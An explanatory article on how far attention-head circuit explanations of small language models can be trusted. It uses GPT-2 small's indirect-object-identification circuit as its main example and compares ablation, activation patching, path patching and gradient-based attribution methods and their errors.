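# How far attention-head explanations of small language models on narrow tasks can be trusted and generalised

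## What a head-level explanation is and what it is used to claim

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. For language models, a common kind of explanation identifies a few attention heads and describes what each contributes to one behaviour. Attention heads are small units, numbering about a hundred in the smallest widely studied models and thousands in large ones. Researchers usually obtain such an explanation in a small model, on a task as narrow as choosing between two names, but they often want to use it to support a claim about how language models in general do that kind of thing. Getting from the measurement to the general claim takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

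### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Nearly all current language models are transformers. Interpretability researchers mostly describe them in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which rewrites the transformer's equations in an equivalent form that is easier to break into parts.

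The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Then come the layers, each with a row of attention heads followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). Heads and MLP blocks together go by the name of components. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying the current vector by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" to it by adding a vector of its own. For layer i, leaving out a rescaling step called layer norm:

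x(i+1) = x(i) + [h(i,0) + h(i,1) + …] + m(i)

Here x(i) is the stream as it enters the layer, h(i,j) is the output of head j, and m(i) is the output of the MLP block. The final stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the components. A component in layer 9 can therefore directly use the output of a component in layer 2.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. A head's output at position p is

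h(p) = Σ A(p,q) · W · x(q), summed over the positions q up to and including p.

The attention weights A(p,q) sum to one and determine where the head attends. They depend on how well a "query" vector computed at p matches a "key" vector computed at q. The matrix W determines what the head carries over from the positions it attends to. As Elhage and colleagues stress, where a head attends and what it carries over are separable, so a full description of the head has to cover both. An MLP block, by contrast, transforms the vector at each position using only that vector.

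After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a logit difference of 3.56 in favour of "Mary" over "John" means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

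Because components add to a shared stream, researchers can draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one can reach another. A circuit is a small part of that graph that they consider responsible for a behaviour. To check it, they ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the model still shows the behaviour. The behaviour has no comparable definition. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task in this literature is a human concept, represented by a dataset of prompts and answers.

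Finding the heads and explaining them are separate jobs. Head-level attribution scores each head, and the scores can be used to rank them. An explanation also assigns roles to heads, such as finding the repeated name or copying the other name to the output. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), software is increasingly used to find the heads, but people still do most of the explaining.

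### Why small models and narrow tasks

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. A researcher can ablate the heads one at a time and look at every attention pattern by eye. The connections are already less manageable: Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted about 32,000 edges in their graph of this model. Qwen3 4B, a modest model by present standards, has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in the count of Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

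The focus on narrow tasks has a similar origin. Conmy and colleagues describe the routine that most circuit studies follow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric for it. They decide how finely to divide the model, then replace activations piece by piece and discard the parts that don't matter. Some researchers had explained a tiny network's behaviour on all its inputs, but Conmy and colleagues called this intractable for language models, "hence the focus on individual tasks". A sharply defined task also keeps the circuit readable, since a vague one would produce a circuit that mixes several mechanisms.

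A convenient task has a one-token answer that can be scored with a single logit, an obvious wrong answer to compare it with, and a template that can produce thousands of prompts. It also allows an easy corrupted prompt, which is a near-copy of the original without the crucial information. One such task is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should prefer any two-digit ending above 17. Another is "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Gould, Ho and colleagues found that two of GPT-2 small's heads can account for most of the model's performance on this second task, using a dataset of seven prompts, one for each day.

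The choice of model also restricts the choice of task. In *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, GPT-2 small got 92% of the name-choosing prompts right, but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and none of the additions. It makes little sense to look for the mechanism of an ability the model lacks, so researchers who want the convenience of a model with 144 heads have few behaviours to choose from. They also tend to reuse tasks that have already been studied. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the name task partly because there was earlier circuit work to compare with. That is sensible for any single study, but it also means that a good deal of the evidence about head-level explanations comes from one task in one model.

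### Indirect object identification

The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it and found the circuit that most later work refers to. The model sees

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, is the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, a list of 100 English first names, and short lists of places and objects. Every inserted word is one token long, so that positions line up from prompt to prompt. For the corrupted version they put three unrelated names in the three slots ("When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to"), which keeps the grammar and leaves no single right answer.

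Across 100,000 prompts, the average logit difference was 3.56, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was 49%. Other studies report lower success rates, 92% in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. These studies use different prompts and may also measure success differently. The logit difference compares only the two names, so explaining it accounts for the model's choice between "Mary" and "John" but not for why the model produces a name there at all.

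Wang and colleagues propose that the model carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Five groups of heads perform the main computation. In the notation below, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

| Role | Heads | Active at | Attends to | What it writes |
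|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 and, less cleanly, 0.10 | the second "John" | the first "John" | where the earlier "John" stands |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 and, less cleanly, 5.8, 5.9 | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | the same kind of pointer, by another route |
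| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token, "to" | the second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token, "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", in a form that raises its logit |

An induction head at the second "John" attends to the word after the first "John", because a previous-token head has recorded at that position that "John" came just before. This mechanism continues repeated phrases in other texts, but the IOI circuit uses it to mark that a name has appeared twice. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for "subject". The full circuit has 26 heads. The remaining ten are eight "backup" heads, which take over when the name movers are removed, and two "negative" heads, which make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each token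 position, but its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144.

The evidence for the name movers' role is strong. Wang and colleagues fed a name through each head's weights, as if the head attended to that name alone, and checked whether the same name came out among the top five tokens. It did more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads they also tested what the signal contains, which a ranking of heads could not have shown. The signal could carry the position of the first "John" or the name itself, so they replaced these heads' output with the output from altered prompts in which one or both signals pointed to the other name. Reversing only the position signal took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means the model now favoured "John". Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. If each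 signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, the logit difference is roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal. Across all the cases they tried, the average error of this formula was 7% of the original difference.

The evidence for the early heads is weaker. Wang and colleagues say that they left out some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They also intervened very little on the MLP blocks, although ablating the first block alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, as did ablating all the later ones together. The heads move the names, but they work on a residual stream that the MLP blocks have already modified, and the explanation covers almost none of what those blocks do.

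The circuit still became a standard reference. Conmy and colleagues used it to test whether their software could rediscover a known answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a reply in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and cites the published work, but wrongly credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

### From a score to a claim about language models

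Suppose a researcher scores all 144 heads on IOI and selects those with high scores. Six things must be true to justify the conclusion "this is how language models identify the indirect object".

1. The score measures the head's causal effect. If 9.9 scores high, then changing its output really does change the model's preference for "Mary", by about the amount the score indicates.
2. The behaviour needs the selected heads, and they are enough to produce it. Without them the preference for "Mary" disappears; with them alone it remains.
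3. The heads are specific to the task. Removing them harms IOI more than it harms unrelated tasks.
4. The account holds on other inputs. It covers other wordings of the same problem as well as the templates that produced it.
5. The account holds in other models, for instance one with the same design that began its training from different random weights.
6. The account holds in larger models, which have more heads and more abilities.

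Even the first premise is limited, because a causal effect is always an effect on a particular metric, over particular prompts, under a particular replacement. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that ablating a circuit shows that this ablation changes behaviour on the prompts tried, but not that the circuit is the only place where such a change is possible, since several accounts of the model's internals may fit the same interventions. The effect also depends on the corrupted prompt. Mueller and colleagues observe that if this prompt only swaps one name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

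Circuit studies most often test necessity and sufficiency. When Wang and colleagues ran their circuit alone, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Yet a set of heads could pass such tests and reveal little about IOI, because nearly everything a model does depends on certain parts, and ablating those would ruin the choice of names along with the rest. Li and Subramani therefore treat specificity as a separate property that needs its own experiment. Wang and colleagues themselves report that the IOI circuit contains general-purpose heads: 5.5 and 6.9 behave as induction heads on random strings of tokens. This doesn't make the explanation wrong, but it does make "the IOI heads" a risky name for them, especially for someone who plans to switch off one ability by removing them.

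The fourth premise concerns the prompts a reader has in mind rather than those a researcher used. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers typically study a circuit only in the prompt format they used to find it, and propose treating the circuit as a hypothesis about the model that needs further testing. The usual procedure does not show whether the circuit varies between prompts, because it averages each component's score over all of them and returns one circuit. Rai and colleagues argue that this procedure assumes from the start that the model handles every example in the same way.

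Wang and colleagues ran one such test themselves. If the model works by removing repeated names, repeating both names in a prompt should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the share of prompts on which the model rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" a third time instead of "Mary" a second time, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. The explanation had correctly predicted a weakness. But the three-step algorithm, taken literally, removes both names and leaves no answer, whereas the model still favoured the right name on more than three quarters of these prompts, so it does something the algorithm does not describe.

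A claim that a head-level explanation extends to other models needs a clear meaning before it can be tested. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes research that characterises one model from research that seeks general truths about language models. A list of heads such as "9.6, 9.9, 10.0" may be a complete result for the first kind of research. It is useless for the second, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and there is no reason to expect head 9.6 of another model to do the same job. A function, a rough depth in the network, or a pattern of connections could carry over, and a researcher has to say which of these the claim is about.

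Model size is a separate premise because results from a second small model can confirm the fifth premise without testing the sixth. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues also found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the output. Some of these heads did not attend to the two names, which suggested to the researchers that the behaviour was more complex.

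How many of the six premises a researcher needs depends on the claim. "In GPT-2 small, on prompts from these 15 templates, these heads produce most of the preference for the indirect object" requires the first two. Calling these heads the model's IOI mechanism, distinct from its general machinery, also requires the third. "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects this way" adds the fourth, because people phrase such sentences in many ways that the templates don't cover. "Language models identify indirect objects by finding the repeated name and suppressing it" requires all six. A reader who gives each premise a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, should give the first two together 81% and all six 53%.

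Wang and colleagues argue for the wide reading by comparing a closely studied task in a single model to a model organism in biology, where work on one species leads to discoveries that matter for others. The comparison is a fair defence of doing the work, but a weaker reason to believe that a particular finding carries over. Biologists can expect species to share mechanisms because they share ancestors, which separately trained language models do not. Any likeness between models would have to come from similar designs, similar training text and the same training objective. Trott finds that the field does not yet have a coherent theory of which of these matter, and for which mechanisms.

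## How a head is given a score

In an invented example, a small model is given the prompt "Review: The film was wonderful. Sentiment:" and has to continue it with "positive" or "negative". On this clean prompt, the logit difference, "positive" minus "negative", is 3.0. The corrupted prompt replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful", and the logit difference falls to −1.0, so the model now favours "negative". Some heads must carry information about the adjective to the last position, where the model gives its answer. Researchers have several ways of scoring how much each head contributes. These methods require different amounts of compute and measure different quantities, so a head can score high on one and near zero on another without either score being wrong.

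### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest method needs one forward pass, meaning one run of the model on the prompt. After normalising the final residual stream, the model computes each token's logit as a dot product with that token's output vector, which is part of the final matrix. Because the stream is a sum of component outputs, the logit difference splits into one term per component, provided that the researcher holds the scale factor of the normalisation, s, at its value on this prompt. For a head whose output at the last position is h, the term is

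direct score = h · (u(positive) − u(negative)) / s

where u(positive) and u(negative) are the two tokens' output vectors. The terms for all the heads, the MLP blocks and the original token vector add up to 3.0, apart from some constants.

The method works on large models because one run scores every component. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied it to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads, on multiple-choice questions. They took each component's contribution to the correct letter and subtracted its average contribution to A, B, C and D. A component that raises all four letters equally scores zero, which suited them because they were studying how the model picks the right letter, not how it produces a letter at all. The logit difference likewise gives zero to a head that raises "positive" and "negative"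 equally.

With s fixed, the score only approximates the effect of removing the head, because removal would change s a little. The larger limitation is that the score covers only the head's direct contribution to the answer. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and direct logit attribution does not measure that.

### Ablation

To find out what depends on a head, a researcher can replace its output with some other vector r and let the rest of the model run as usual:

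ablation score = M(clean) − M(clean, with h replaced by r)

M is the metric, here the logit difference. Scoring every head takes one run per head, so 144 for GPT-2 small, plus one run with nothing replaced. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the practice to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed very little.

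The methods differ in how they choose r. Zero ablation sets r to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, because later components may depend on the head's usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. The library *reward-lens* (2026), which applies these methods to models that score a chatbot's answers, recommends zero ablation only where no contrasting input is available.

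Mean ablation sets r to the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters a great deal. Averaging over positive and negative reviews would erase the verdict that a head carries, but averaging over positive reviews alone would leave it in place, and the head would look useless. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name corrupted prompts because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would still contain the information that some name is repeated. They averaged separately for each template, since the word at a given position can be a verb in one template and a name in another.

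Resampling ablation sets r to the head's output on a different prompt. Lieberum and colleagues used another question from the same set with a different correct answer. Because the head can produce this replacement itself, the model is less likely to break merely because it receives an unusual vector. Li and Subramani also list optimal ablation, which sets r to the constant that least damages the model's predictions.

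### Activation patching

If the second prompt is a matched corrupted prompt, resampling ablation becomes one direction of activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general procedure:

1. Run the model on one prompt and store the outputs of its components.
2. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one head's output with the stored one. Everything later in the model computes from the altered stream.
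3. Record the logit difference.
4. Repeat for every head.

Ablating a head removes everything it carries, whereas patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. When the prompts differ only in "wonderful" and "dreadful", patching gives high scores to heads that process the adjective or its verdict, and low scores to heads that register that the text is English or a review.

A researcher can copy in either direction. Copying corrupted outputs into the clean run ("noising") shows which heads are necessary for the behaviour. Copying clean outputs into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows which heads are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can pick out different components, which Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example where heads A and B both feed a later component C, and C alone affects the output.

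| | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A alone | the behaviour breaks | no effect, because B is still clean |
| Denoising A alone | no effect, because B is still corrupted | the behaviour returns |

Denoising, which copies a component's clean output into a corrupted run, favours late components. A late component's clean output was computed from clean versions of everything before it, so copying it in can restore the answer while every earlier head remains corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a head copies "Nobel" to the next position and a neuron recognises the combination. Noising, which copies corrupted outputs into a clean run, finds both the head and the neuron, while denoising finds only the neuron.

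### What a recovery of 0.5 means

Suppose denoising one head in the sentiment example raises the logit difference from −1.0 to 1.0. Researchers usually express this as a fraction of the distance between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5

The score means that, on this pair of prompts, replacing the head's output in the corrupted run with its output from the clean run moves the logit difference halfway to its clean value. This is a causal claim, because someone changed the head's output and measured the effect, but it is narrow because it covers only this change on this pair of prompts.

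A recovery of 0.5 does not mean that the head produces half of the behaviour. If an early head passes the verdict to a late one, which writes it to the output, restoring the early head also restores the late one, and both may score 0.5 for the same effect. The recoveries of all the heads can add up to more than 1, or to nearly nothing if restoring each head has little effect unless another is restored too. A recovery of 0.5 also does not imply that the clean run would lose half of its preference without the head. If a second head carries the same verdict, noising the first might lower the logit difference only from 3.0 to 2.6, a loss of 0.1 on the same scale.

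The score also depends on the metric. If the two labels share all of the probability, the same patch raises the probability of "positive" from 27% to 73%, against 95% on the clean prompt, which is a recovery of 0.68. Measured by accuracy, the recovery is 1, because the answer goes from wrong to right. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most of these metrics, because components add to the stream and the logits are close to a linear function of it. A head that always adds 1 to the logit difference therefore gets about the same score whatever the other heads are doing. But they also point out that a patch can raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model, because the wrong label has the higher logit in the corrupted run and the damage can leave the two labels about equal. In the example, a patch that moved the logit difference from −1.0 to 0 would score 0.25 without supplying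 any information about the word "wonderful".

The size of a half recovery also depends on the corrupted prompt. For IOI, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name, which leaves the model with almost no preference between "John" and "Mary". Its logit difference is 0.03, against 3.80 on clean prompts, so a recovery of 0.5 is a change of about 1.9. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) makes "Mary" the giver instead, which reverses the preference, so the same fraction is a larger change in logit difference. The two corruptions also test for different things, because the first removes the repetition of a name and the second changes which name is repeated.

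Finally, the recovery of 0.5 does not show what information the head carries. It could be the word "wonderful", a general sense of approval or the label "positive" itself.

### Direct effect, total effect and path patching

A patched head may have written the answer itself or passed something to a later component that did. Lieberum and colleagues separate the two cases. The total effect of component A on component B is the change in B when A's output changes and everything between them responds. The direct effect is the change in B when only the value that passes straight from A to B changes. Because the input to B is a sum, a researcher can isolate the direct effect by editing that sum:

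new input to B = old input − A(original prompt) + A(other prompt)

If B is the model's output, ablation and activation patching measure total effects, while direct logit attribution measures direct effects. These can differ greatly. In Chinchilla, head 24.18 had a much larger total effect than direct effect. It moves information from the text of the correct answer to the last position, where later heads use it to find the right letter. The two components with the largest direct effects had considerably smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this, but suspected that later parts of the model weaken logits that are too strong.

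Path patching measures the effect of one component through one chosen connection. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the IOI circuit, with four forward passes for a given sender and receiver:

1. Run the original prompt and store all outputs.
2. Do the same for the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head held at its original output. Record the input that the receiver would get.
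4. Run the original prompt once more, change only the receiver's input to the recorded one, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues first applied this method with the model's output as the receiver, and identified the three name movers and the two negative heads. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver, found the four S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards from there. Later researchers extended the method to any number of paths at once, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

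Path patching can separate cases that look identical under ordinary patching. A head may affect the answer only through a second head, or it may affect the answer directly while the second head strengthens or weakens the result. The third run holds the other heads fixed but recomputes the MLP blocks, so Wang and colleagues count effects that reach the output through an MLP block as "direct". Direct logit attribution excludes these effects, so two studies that report a head's direct effect may be measuring different quantities.

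### Estimates from gradients

Running GPT-2 small once per head is practical, but running it once for each of its roughly 32,000 edges is much less so, especially since a study needs many prompt pairs. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that the automated search of Conmy and colleagues uses a separate forward pass for each edge.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. The gradient of the metric with respect to a head's output gives the rate at which the metric changes when each number in that output changes slightly. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the corrupted and the clean output gives

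estimated effect = (h(corrupted) − h(clean)) · ∂M/∂h, with the gradient taken on the clean run

This is a linear approximation around the clean run, and it would be exact if the metric were a linear function of the head's output. A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives the gradients for all components at once. The method therefore requires two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads there are. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scores every edge of the graph this way. The score for an edge still uses the change in the sender's output, but the gradient is taken with respect to the receiver's input.

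The gradient estimate fails if the metric is flat at the starting point and changes only further along. Syed and colleagues give the extreme case of KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities over all next tokens have moved from the original ones. Before any patch the divergence is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero and every edge scores zero.

EAP-IG deals with flat spots by taking the gradient at several points and averaging. Hanna and colleagues feed the model blends of the two prompts, made by mixing their token vectors. In the sentiment example the adjective would be one fifth of the way from "dreadful" to "wonderful", then two fifths, and so on up to the clean prompt. With z and z′ for the token vectors of the clean and the corrupted prompt, the score of a head is

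estimated effect = (h(corrupted) − h(clean)) · (1/m) Σ ∂M(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂h, summed over k = 1 to m

Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the method takes about five times as much compute as attribution patching. The intermediate points seem to matter less than the method's name suggests. When they averaged only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, the resulting circuits were about as faithful on five of their six tasks.

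Relevance patching keeps the product and replaces the gradient with another signal. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take that signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes credit for the output backwards through the network, with rules intended to keep the total constant from layer to layer. If ρ is the resulting coefficient for a head, then

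estimated effect = (h(corrupted) − h(clean)) · ρ

This is an ordinary backward pass that treats some parts of the computation, such as the scale factor in each normalisation, as constants. It takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report larger gains in accuracy for MLP blocks and the residual stream than for heads.

The choice of constants also affects which heads can get credit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, whereas Li and Subramani also treated the attention weights as constants. With those weights held constant, credit cannot pass backwards through a change in where a head attends, so a head that works mainly by changing where later heads attend, as the S-inhibition heads do, would get no credit for that effect.

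| Method | Effect on the output | Cost of scoring GPT-2 small's 144 heads on one prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | direct | 1 forward pass (clean prompt only) |
| Zero ablation | total | 145 forward passes (clean prompt only) |
| Activation patching, one direction | total | 146 forward passes |
| Path patching to the output | direct, including paths through MLP blocks | up to 290 forward passes |
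| Attribution patching | estimate of total | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with m = 5 | estimate of total | about 5 times attribution patching |
| RelP | estimate of total | 2 forward, 1 backward |

### From scores to a circuit

All of these methods produce a list of numbers, but defining a circuit requires deciding whether to include each component or edge. Syed and colleagues use the simplest rule, a top-k cut. They keep the k edges with the largest scores and report results for every k. Li and Subramani first keep the top 10% of components on each prompt, about 119 in Qwen3 4B, and then keep only those selected on at least half of the prompts. They also tried values from 1% to 30% for the first cut and up to 100% for the second, but nothing in the model singles out any of these values.

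A faithfulness threshold looks more principled because it bases the circuit's size on how well the circuit performs. Tigges and colleagues rank edges with EAP-IG and look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. They use a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible sizes, starting with a range from one edge to 5% of all edges. This search is guaranteed to find the smallest size only if adding edges never makes a circuit worse, but edges from negative heads can make it worse. The search also considers only circuits built from one ranking of the edges. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10^43 possible subsets, too many to check, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit studies typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit.

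The figure of 80% can also mean several things. In the sentiment example, 80% of the clean logit difference is 2.4. If the scale starts from the corrupted run, as in the faithfulness score of Hanna and colleagues, the circuit has to reach only 2.2. Lieberum and colleagues selected the 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) that made up 80% of the sum of all positive direct effects. That percentage is a share of the scores and doesn't measure whether those components can do the task.

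Researchers must also decide how to treat negative scores. Hanna and colleagues select edges by the absolute size of their scores. They say that keeping only the helpful edges would produce a circuit that performs better but omits parts of the model that significantly affect the behaviour by working against it. The highest-scoring edges also may not form a path from the prompt to the answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that feeds something already included, and then delete the parts with no connection to the input. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, this last step deleted everything in the circuits of 100 and 200 edges that they built from plain attribution patching scores.

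The choice of cut-off matters more when the scores don't fall into two clear groups. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found a few components with moderately large direct effects followed by a long tail of small ones, so a slightly different threshold would have given a different list. The list of 26 heads in the IOI circuit also depends on a cut-off. Wang and colleagues counted eight heads as backups because their effect exceeded 2% once the name movers were removed. They call this choice arbitrary but add that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. The scoring method can matter more than the cut-off. When Li and Subramani applied the same cut-offs to EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same task, the resulting circuits shared on average only 23% of the components that appeared in either.

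Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at a circuit's size and performance together, since recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Hanna and colleagues plot faithfulness for circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, which shows the trade-off across that range. Anyone who wants to name the heads responsible still has to choose a circuit size.

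## When the score misstates a head's effect

Researchers choose a circuit's heads by their scores, so errors in the scores can become errors in the circuit. If an important head scores near zero, researchers leave it out and have no reason to look at it again. The premise that a score measures a head's causal effect therefore needs checking before the other premises.

### Where the gradient is flat

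Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens. Its weight on the first token is a sigmoid of d, the difference between the two tokens' attention scores:

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

On the clean prompt d is 6, so the head puts 99.8% of its attention on the first token. On the corrupted prompt d is 0 and the weight is 50%. Moving d from 6 to 0 changes the weight by about 0.50. Attribution patching multiplies the change in d, 6, by the slope at the clean point, 0.0025, and predicts a change of 0.015. This estimate is more than thirty times too small because the curve is nearly flat at 6 and steepens only as d approaches 0. A gradient taken at the corrupted end overestimates the change, since the slope there is 0.25, which predicts a change of 1.5 in a weight that cannot exceed 1.

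Averaging repairs this, because the average slope over an interval, multiplied by the interval's length, is exactly the change across it. Five equally spaced points have these slopes:

| d | 6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.0025 | 0.0081 | 0.0259 | 0.0763 | 0.1779 |

Their average is 0.058, which gives an estimate of 0.35. That is still too low, because each point lies at the flatter end of its fifth of the interval. Using the midpoints gives 0.498. With enough points, both estimates converge on the true value.

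EAP-IG applies this idea less exactly. The rule holds when only the head's output changes along the path, but EAP-IG blends the token vectors of the two prompts, which changes every component at once. Even with many points, its score may differ from the effect of patching one head alone. The exact version needs separate backward passes for each head. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the compute required at about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with eight billion parameters.

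Saturated attention can cause estimates to miss important components in real models too. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared estimated with true effects in the open model Pythia-12B, scoring each head's queries, keys and values separately. Many queries and keys with large true effects ranked low in the estimates, and patching these often changed the attention weights a great deal. The researchers then recomputed the attention weights exactly after each patch and used the gradient only for the steps that follow. This greatly reduced the number of missed components and took less compute than two extra forward passes.

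A head's estimated effect can also be zero because its direct and indirect parts cancel. For example, a head might raise the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through a later head, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by a ninth, the estimate is zero. Kramár and colleagues counter this by repeating the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked at a time, so that the two parts don't cancel in every pass. They also recommend real patching of the top-ranked components one by one, to remove false alarms, and of random groups of the others, to bound how large an effect the estimates could have missed.

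Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network after the patched component. If a patch changes a head's output h by δ, the effect on the metric is

M(h + δ) − M(h) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. H holds the second derivatives of the metric, which describe how the gradient changes as h moves and take into account everything that comes after the head. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared this curvature with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), and a correction using only the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. They conclude that corrections confined to the nearest nonlinearity are incomplete. They count Kramár and colleagues' method among these, but did not run it in their comparison.

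The second term is affordable, because one additional backward pass gives the product Hδ without computing H itself. For a large δ, a researcher can divide the change into several steps and correct each one. In the sigmoid example, a single correction at 6 raises the estimate from 0.015 to only 0.059, while five corrected steps give 0.488. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

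| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia-410M, the heads' outputs changed so much that a single correction overshot. On factual recall, the correction hardly helped, and averaging gradients over ten points did no better in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. This suggests that more steps would not remove the error.

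How much a misstated score changes a circuit depends on where the cut-off for including heads falls. On IOI in GPT-2 small, uncorrected attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects. But it ranked head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, 27th instead of 7th because it underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. One correction raised the head to 12th.

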